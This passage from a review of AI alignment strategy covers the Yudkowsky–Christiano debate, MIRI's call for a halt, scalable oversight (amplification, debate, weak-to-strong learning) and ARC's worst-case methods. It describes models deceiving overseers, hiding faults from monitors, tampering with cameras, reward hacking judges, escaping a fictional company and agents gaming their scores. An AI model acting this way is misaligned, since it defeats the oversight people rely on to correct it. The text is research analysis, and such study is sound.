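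Wentworth argues that research should concentrate on futures in which iteration fails, because people will probably survive if it works. This division is too simple, because iteration can work partly, or only if enough people look for faults in time, and ordinary research could then decide whether people survive. Researchers can also sometimes find small test cases for a problem that seems impossible to study by experiment. Hidden faults are a good reason to look for better ways of noticing failures, but they do not by themselves show that a theory completed in advance would find those faults.

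### Replies from those who expect to learn from weaker systems

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts premise 1, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from this that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal, so he rejects the conclusion that trial and error is unreliable. Most of his objections are to premise 2, about the difference between weak and strong systems.

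On concealment, he points out that researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous. Solving it would expose the problems it hides, so researchers could study those too. If they fail to solve it, the hidden problems hardly matter, because the deception is already fatal. In the example with 20 problems, the ten late ones therefore lower the overall chance of success only slightly. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's argument from ordering, but it assumes that researchers have time to deal with the late problems once they are visible. If they handled the ten problems one at a time, and each took one two-month correction loop, the work would take 20 months, and developers would have to hold back stronger systems in the meantime.

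Christiano also disputes that there will be a great leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. He says developers keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises, so no method has to keep them aligned through the whole increase at once. This argument assumes roughly continuous growth, so it would fail if there were a jump, even in a slow takeoff.

He is less opposed to premise 3, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He agrees that an AI will learn an accurate picture of the world more robustly than a habit of being nice. But he rejects the comparison with natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison. In his view, careful breeders selecting people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have succeeded across the present range of human behaviour, and the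 process might break down only far beyond it. This leaves open whether the same approach would work for a superintelligence.

He also considers MIRI's failure to find a formula for shutdown weak evidence about alignment's difficulty, because few people had worked on the problem and one small institute would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is.

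Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He also says that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of iteration, and that a plan that worked on paper would leave people much better prepared if the problem turned out to be severe and arrived quickly.

Some researchers accept that a sharp left turn may happen but think alignment could survive it. Under their plan, developers would look for a model that already has good aims and understands its own situation before the turn. Such a model would want to keep its aims and could help preserve them as its abilities grew. These researchers accept most of premise 3 but deny that losing the old safeguards must be fatal. However, a model might not be able to reflect on its aims until it had the general planning ability that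 the turn brings. It might also keep the same aims and still become dangerous. For example, an AI that tries to earn its users' approval may be helpful while honest work is the best way to get it, but less helpful once it can manipulate them.

A more direct objection to premise 3 is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, describes both positions and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who imagine an AI learning on its own for long periods tend to expect its behaviour to drift, while people who imagine close supervision expect overseers to keep correcting it. The review only partly reconciles the two positions, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

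*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes up Christiano's point about small steps. It argues that although GPT-5.4 is harder to align than GPT-3, developers only need a method that carries over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then another for the next step, rather than one that works on both GPT-3 and GPT-5.4. The essay adds that the sharp gain Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2026, although developers already used AI heavily in AI research.

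Commenters on the essay were not persuaded. One was unsurprised that AI research had not yet produced a sharp gain, because people still had to keep it on course. This commenter argued that small steps work while systems are unable or unwilling to resist, but stop working when a system sees a chance to outmanoeuvre its developers before they update their defences. Another argued that Anthropic's tests for misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that this assumption was becoming less reliable. Both sides can therefore explain why there have been no sharp gains so far. They differ over how much useful alignment work AI systems will do before such a gain, which the essay treats as the central disagreement.

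According to another commenter, Christiano now puts the chance of a slow takeoff, which he defines by growth in world output, at 40%, down from about two in three. This change does not commit him to solving alignment first, because his replies to premise 2 require capability to increase in gradual steps, not output to grow slowly. But a faster takeoff would leave developers less time to take those steps.

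### From theory to a halt

People who accept the four-step argument but doubt that researchers will solve alignment in time can instead try to stop capabilities from growing. MIRI came to favor this approach. Its January 2024 strategy update said that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that the organization had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

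In May 2024 MIRI said its public work aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it considered anything less insufficient. Later that year, a member of its communications team wrote in reply to a forum post by Roko that MIRI had set up a technical governance team and still did some alignment research, though much less than before. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the argument to general readers and calls for an international halt.

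The demand for a worldwide halt follows from Yudkowsky's earlier argument in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that if only the leading developers hold back, they gain some time, but cheaper hardware and better algorithms eventually allow weaker groups to build AGI. Removing this time limit would require stopping progress in both hardware and algorithms everywhere, which is a far larger undertaking than a pause by one company.

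Christiano had given MIRI some encouragement in this direction two years earlier. He thought a policy of not building powerful AI would be very difficult because it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed. But he thought the chance of restricting powerful computers through ordinary political influence was higher than Yudkowsky's own estimates of humanity's chance of survival. He also considered political influence a better route than having one laboratory use an AGI to impose restrictions.

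Critics of the campaign doubt that MIRI can win the support it needs. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that a treaty becomes more likely as more technical experts favour it. Prominent researchers already agree that the risk is real, but MIRI would still have to convince them that an indefinite halt is better than trying hard to align AI. The commenter thinks MIRI has argued this less well than some other researchers have argued their positions. Yudkowsky's pessimism about every technical approach does not help if outsiders cannot follow his detailed reasons for it.

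A halt would also solve only part of the problem Yudkowsky describes. It would give theorists more time and allow slow harms from existing systems to become apparent. But researchers could not study stronger systems while building them was banned, and there would still be a first critical try when development resumed.

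## Oversight that grows stronger with each AI system

The solve-first approach and a worldwide halt both require enough calendar time before dangerous systems exist. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, depends less on calendar time. Developers use AI systems they already trust to help them supervise slightly stronger ones, so their ability to spot mistakes rises with the ability of the systems they check. This help improves with each new generation, whether generations appear every two years or every two weeks, as long as growth is approximately continuous.

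Christiano described the idea in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. His best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. He thinks this transition can only go well if some AI systems look out for human interests during it. Those systems would do a great deal of thinking in that short time.

### Iterated amplification

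Developers can train a model on human judgements only if people are able to judge the task. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a cat, but few can tell which of two plans for a city's public transport will turn out better. Waiting to see would take about ten years. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to build judgements on hard questions out of answers to easier ones:

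1. A person, H, takes a question that is too hard for the current model, X. H breaks it into smaller questions, gives each to a copy of X, and combines the answers. The team of H and the copies is called Amplify^H(X).
2. Developers train X to imitate the team, so that it learns to give directly an answer that took the team several steps.
3. H repeats the process with copies of the improved X, and the team can now answer harder questions.

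In the transport example, H might ask which plan is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. To judge usefulness, the team might ask which routes and groups of passengers each plan serves well. H also has to decide how much added convenience would justify a higher cost, and the hope is that X learns these value judgements along with the skill.

At first X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns only the simplest answers. Later H mostly coordinates. If every question splits into three, then after ten rounds of training X can answer questions that would otherwise break down into about 59,000 elementary ones, although H never deals with more than three at a time.

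Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzle-like tasks. In one of them, the model being trained sees a rule for rearranging 64 items and must say where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. To find its position after 40 applications, the overseer asks where it is after 20, then asks where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program stood in for the human overseer, so these results do not show that people can split up real problems.

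Some problems may not divide at all. A mathematician may have to keep a whole problem in mind to see the idea that solves it. Christiano and colleagues reply that the teamwork does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them, without having to follow the team's steps. This is a good answer for tasks that divide badly, but on tasks where the team does no better than a single copy, X stops improving, while developers who use other training methods can keep building stronger systems.

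### The induction argument

The safety case for amplification has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. The first overseer is a person working alone, who has the right aims and is more capable than the untrained model.
2. If an overseer is aligned and more capable than the model it trains, that model comes out aligned.
3. A person working with copies of an aligned model forms a team that is also aligned, and more capable than a single copy.
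4. Every model in the sequence therefore comes out aligned.

Nothing in the argument refers to calendar time. It would apply equally to ten generations in twenty years and ten generations in one.

The puzzle experiments support the claims about capability but don't show whether alignment carries over. The team stayed what Christiano and colleagues call "modestly smarter" than X throughout training, but X might still imitate the team on the training questions and behave differently elsewhere, as Soares expects after a sharp left turn. It might also learn which of its faults the team overlooks, like the system in Carlsmith's example that tells only undetectable lies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an extra safeguard, the team also inspects the model itself whenever its training target changes.

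### Debate

Amplification is meant to make the overseer stronger than the model, while debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to make the overseer's task easier. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The central claim is that judging is easier than answering, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

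*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version. The judge now has to check only which version of the library the program uses, not the whole program.

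If an argument has a million steps and each exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges leave one step for the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a judge's work by how much of the transcript the judge must inspect, and concludes that very little can be enough even for complex problems. This would help in a fast takeoff, when human review may be the slowest part of the correction loop.

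A dishonest debater can defeat this process by splitting an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. The honest opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to locate it, so the judge sees a long argument with no visible flaw. Researchers had run into such obfuscated arguments in experiments by 2020. An earlier protocol avoided them by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but this gives up most of the saving.

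In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, divides her argument into claims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob no longer has to find the hidden flaw to win. He wins if he gives low probabilities to a set of obscure claims and Alice cannot show where he is mistaken.

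Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with comparable computation. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her claims do not greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a probability of 0.999, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.90, but if each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion's probability is only about 0.37. People can rarely judge probabilities that finely, so the protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct.

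The theorems therefore favour safety over usefulness. They also assume that people answer the small final questions correctly, and that training leads both systems to play the game well. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

### How small errors add up

In the induction argument, each step is certain to succeed. If each generation instead has an independent 0.99 probability of passing its alignment on to the next, the chance that all n steps succeed is 0.99^n, which is about 0.90 for ten steps and 0.82 for twenty. The number of steps depends on how far capability rises, so a fast takeoff carries the same total risk as a slow one, but over less time.

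Only uncaught errors compound. If checks between generations found and repaired half of the failures, each step would succeed with probability 0.995, and the probability that all twenty steps succeed would again be about 0.90.

However, the steps are probably not independent. Each generation learns from similar data by similar methods, so later overseers may miss the same faults as earlier ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Typical correlations between human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3.

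Dependence between failures can make the simple calculation overstate or understate the risk. If a single flaw in the shared method accounted for all the risk, the chain would succeed or fail as a whole, and twenty steps would be as safe as one. But shared blind spots make extra checks less useful. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss 0.1%, while three with identical blind spots would still miss 10%.

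The probability of success may also fall as the systems get stronger. If the chance of failure is 1% at the first step and rises by one percentage point at each later step, all ten steps succeed only 57% of the time. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A misaligned model would also help oversee the next one, and could deliberately hide faults from the people it works with.

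### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

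p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here p is the overseer's chance of winning, E_G is its rating and E_H is the opponent's. Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each of the two roles and compared these with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. In an ordinary contest, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten times out of eleven.

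| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest estimate, but it is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All the estimates assume that developers use the best number of intermediate steps, and the estimates fall further against stronger opponents.

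These results are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues told models to behave deceptively, and a system with its own hidden aims may behave differently. Another language model decided who won the wargames. The researchers also measured single steps and combined the results mathematically, and they acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors better or worse.

Their formula is still useful for comparing one large step with several small ones. Suppose that both ratings rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the overseer has an 800-point advantage against a system of equal ability, so it succeeds 99% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. Developers want to get from a trusted model to one 800 points stronger.

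| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 points | 91% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 points | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 80 points | 98% | 85% |
| 20 | 40 points | 99% | 78% |

A single large step is riskiest here because the gap cancels the overseer's whole advantage. Splitting the step in two helps a great deal, but beyond about five steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

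Small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over a system of equal ability. Without one, a single step of 400 points would succeed 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points only 6%. Engels and colleagues likewise find that a single step is best in games that favour the opponent. The value of small steps therefore depends on whether methods such as debate give overseers an advantage.

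### Recent tests of debate and AI judges

Evidence from human judges is modestly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants in total. The participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and about half started with a false belief about the subject. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

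An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above chance when there are two answers to choose from. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more heavily, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether people learned anything beyond the claim that was debated.

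Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models started out much more accurate than the human judges, so they had less room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. An AI judge can therefore be more accurate than a person even if debate helps it less.

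Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three pairs, cutting the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

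A judge also has to stay reliable when its verdicts are used to train a model. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. Without a critic, the model convinced the judge more and more often while its answers became less accurate. When they also trained the model to give the judge criticisms of its own solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

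The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than this small gain, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an additional round of debate made up for it. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues capped the length of the criticisms. Caps of up to 150 words worked, but they can cut off explanations that would have helped the judge.

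A small gap between judge and model may not be enough if the judge is poor. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics using 12 model-judge pairs. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of its model was fooled after 26 training steps, while a better judge only five times the size of its model lasted for 90. Across all 12 pairs, better judges were fooled less deeply. The judge was at least as large as the model in nearly all of them, so the results are limited evidence about judges weaker than the model. Wang also could not clearly separate the effect of judge quality from the effect of the gap. If quality matters more, a chain of improving overseers would benefit, provided the judges improve faster than the tasks become harder to judge.

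### Learning from a weaker teacher

Amplification and debate try to give the overseer an advantage, while weak-to-strong generalisation is the hope that a strong model can learn the right behaviour even from a teacher that makes mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced the standard test, in which researchers train a strong model on a weak model's answers. The usual measure is how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the strong model could reach with correct answers is recovered. For example, if those scores are 60% and 80%, a strong model that scores 70% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered half of the gap.

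Later theory helps explain when this works. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the strong model must already have learned useful concepts in its general training, although the proof relies on a simplified model of the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) limit the result, and that training for too long makes the strong model copy the teacher's mistakes. Using a weak teacher therefore doesn't remove the need to improve the overseer.

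The method also works less well on questions unfamiliar to the teacher, where a chain of oversight would need it most. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that strong models usually show less of their ability when the questions differ from those the teacher learned from. A new generation of AI is likely to face such questions, because it can attempt tasks the last one could not. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) finds signs that, when two training goals conflict, strong models may behave worse in areas their teachers do not understand. It cautions that the teachers' mistakes could explain some of its results.

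A high score on one test may not carry over to another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models in seven days, while a team of Claude agents that devised and tested its own methods recovered 97%. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agents also found unintended ways to raise their scores, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

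### Jumps and the time each step takes

A jump in capability would force developers to take one large step instead of the several small ones they had planned. In the illustration based on the Elo formula, this would reduce the chance of success from 88% to 50%, no matter how slow the takeoff was. Researchers disagree about how likely jumps are.

Developers might be able to create the missing intermediate models. If a new algorithm caused the jump, they could first use it to train smaller models, which might fall between the old and new generations in ability. They would have to do this before training the large model, so they would need some warning that the algorithm was unusually powerful. But if general ability appeared only above a certain size, there might be no intermediate models.

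Even without jumps, oversight depends partly on calendar time, because each step needs some human work. In the puzzle experiments, the most demanding task required 24,000 examples of how to split up a question. At five minutes each, one person would need 2,000 hours to produce them, but 50 people could do it in a working week. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. Still, developers can speed up this work by hiring more people, which wouldn't shorten a long safety trial.

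If a one-year takeoff contained ten generations, developers would have about five weeks for each. A team that needed two months to check and correct each model would have to either delay the next generation or let a model it had not finished checking oversee the next one.

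## Methods designed for the worst case

Whether AI can reliably oversee stronger AI depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether capability will jump and whether successive models will share blind spots. Christiano, who helped devise both amplification and debate, has also looked for training methods that would work even if all such facts turned out to be unfavorable, an approach he described in *My research methodology* (2021).

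He wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. This goal is narrower than perfect alignment, because a system that sometimes misunderstands a request would not count as egregiously misaligned.

### Looking for a story of failure

The method alternates between inventing training algorithms and trying to break them on paper:

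1. Propose an algorithm for training an AI.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system. The story does not have to be likely.
3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change the algorithm or find a new one, and start again. If nobody can find such a story, build the system and test it.

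In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each plan it might carry out. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras in a way no rater could recognise and makes them show pleasant but false scenes. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the story is plausible.

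Iterated amplification, in which copies of a model help a person judge its work, fails in a similar scenario. The AI's picture of the world comes from a vast search during training that nobody can divide into smaller questions for the copies to answer. The AI may then know things about the cameras that the team cannot find out.

A third algorithm searches only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano first imagined it failing because the AI learned to simulate every atom. This story was inconsistent, since a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. But the AI might instead use concepts that are simpler than atoms and still foreign to people, so the algorithm could still fail.

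Each round takes thought but no training runs, and finding one failure story is often easier than accurately describing how an algorithm behaves in practice. If every algorithm fails, Christiano would try to combine the stories into a general argument for why alignment may be impossible. He would consider that a useful result too, because it would show which extra assumptions a working method needs.

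### The cost of a safe method

Christiano also requires an algorithm to be competitive, so he rejects any that costs much more than unsafe training or produces a much less useful system. Without this requirement the problem would be easy, because an AI that does nothing would not deceive anyone. But developers under commercial pressure would probably not use such an AI.

He notes that it matters a great deal whether a safe method is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive as an unsafe one. Davidson's figures for the growth of effective compute give a rough idea of how much. If effective compute in training grows fivefold a year, a developer whose method doubles the cost of training reaches each level of capability about five months after an equally funded rival. If the method is 101 times as expensive, the delay is nearly three years. If effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, the delays shrink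 to less than two months and about one year. Faster growth therefore shortens the delay from a given extra cost, but the rival's systems remain just as far ahead in effective compute.

### Why speed would matter less

Most ways of avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks learn, how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and how this changes as they grow. Researchers learn this by studying each generation of models, and a short takeoff leaves little time for that. A worst-case method does not have to wait for these findings, because its designers have already considered the bad possibilities. Christiano thinks one advantage of such algorithms is that they could work even if nobody knows what future AI will look like or "how quickly it will advance".

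By the same reasoning, a worst-case method should also cope with a jump in capability, though he does not make this point. Unlike a chain of overseers, a training method that works for any plausible network does not need systems of intermediate strength.

These methods would still depend somewhat on time. Christiano expects the practical work of building, debugging and measuring a method to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments backed by years of failed attempts to find a failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments could still reveal a mistake, and developers would then need the correction loop.

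Christiano's approach, like the solve-first approach, develops theory in advance. But it starts from machine learning as developers practise it, rather than from the ideal reasoners of MIRI's agent foundations, and aims for an algorithm developers could run. Christiano also does not want practical work to wait for the theory. In 2021 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

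### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano founded, has applied this method to a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has when people cannot check the answer.

In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the lens. To forecast the image correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft and the photograph somewhere in its internal computations, but its forecast is just a picture of a diamond.

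Developers could train a second network, the reporter, to read those computations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases in which people know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One reports the information in the predictor's computations. The other works out what a person would believe after looking at the camera image and reports that. Both give the same answers whenever people are right. They differ only when the image misleads people, which is when developers most need an accurate answer.

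Obvious fixes have counterexamples:

| Proposed fix | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Train on harder cases, which people judge with help from AI | The reporter learns what people with that help would believe, and is wrong wherever they would still be wrong. |
| Favour the simpler reporter | The predictor may use concepts so unlike human ones that translating them takes a more complicated program than imitating a person. |
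| Favour the reporter that needs less computation | If the predictor's picture of the world is very detailed, translating it may take longer than imitating a person's rough reasoning. |

These failures might not occur in a real network, and experiments might show that honest reporters are common. That would not meet Christiano's standard, because the next generation of networks might be different. A longer takeoff would not solve the problem by itself, since more training cases of the same kind would fit both reporters equally well.

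### Why sampling misses rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on analysing a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often the network would fail. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the purpose with a simple safety scheme. Developers build a detector that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not. They then search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, and train the model to make catastrophes less likely. To do this, they need to know the probability of a catastrophe even when it is tiny.

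The usual way to estimate a probability is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N trials is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs with probability p takes about 3/p trials. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is about three million trials. Measuring its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, and so about 100 million trials. Yet a service that handled 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

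Three million short questions are affordable, but if each trial is a task that takes the model eight hours, the trials add up to about 2,700 years of running time. Developers can run them in parallel, but then they need all the computing power at once, and they would have to repeat the trials for every new generation of models. Random trials also reveal nothing about situations that nobody stages convincingly. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) warns that a highly intelligent system may not fall for staged temptations.

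Knowing how a model works can greatly reduce the number of trials needed for the estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and analysis shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is 10^−18. Estimating that by sampling would take roughly 10^18 trials, while measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total.

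This scheme is incomplete even in theory, because a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Alignment Research Center staff treat this as a separate problem.

### The matching sampling principle

Real networks will rarely have a structure as neat as three independent conditions. ARC claims more generally that analysis can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, which it calls the matching sampling principle.

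Let M_θ(x) be the output of a network with weights θ (theta) on input x. In the safety scheme, this is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The principle conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every network of that type a short explanation π (pi) of its structure, such that

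(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)]

Here E[M_θ(x)] is the true average, and G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights.

The statement has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's actual version therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, with the error averaged over them.

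The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^100 possible inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would suggest an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 known cases, so its estimate rises to 100/2^100, which is practically 0. It would give 1 only if the explanation included a reason for the network always to output 1. This matters for detecting deception, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a test would pass any number of tests.

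For practical use, developers also have to find the explanation. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build it alongside training, using an amount of computing power proportional to what training uses. If the two amounts were equal, the total would double, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe. People would not have to read the explanation, and probably could not. If this worked, the checking would grow with the computing power that developers use for each model and would need little human review, which is the hardest part of the correction loop to speed up.

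### Results on simple networks

ARC has shown that analysis can be more efficient than sampling for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron. Each layer of a perceptron multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of perceptrons with random weights without running them on any inputs.

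They start from a known bell-shaped distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. To keep this manageable, they describe the distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the next describe how values vary together, and the higher ones describe departures from a bell shape. Tracking more cumulants gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with width. The proof holds only for high accuracy, with ε² no larger than about 1/n², and for a limited class of activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's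 accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The results on rare events matter more for safety. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), sampling is almost useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N, where N is the number of samples. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the paper's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. For example, the computation needed for 10,000 samples could be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

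However, these networks were untrained. The higher cumulants are small enough to ignore in a random network, but training may make particular ones important. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The missing step is a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

Even the first step is incomplete, because the algorithms break down as the number of layers grows. In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on networks with eight hidden layers. The algorithms do less arithmetic than sampling but often take longer to run, because ARC has not tuned them for real hardware.

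Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, while the largest models have trillions. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reply from ARC's side says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone, and that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks by its own standard.

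### Whether the bar is too high

In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. Many people thought this was far too optimistic. One commenter on *My research methodology* objected that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising strongly for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch a system that avoids it.

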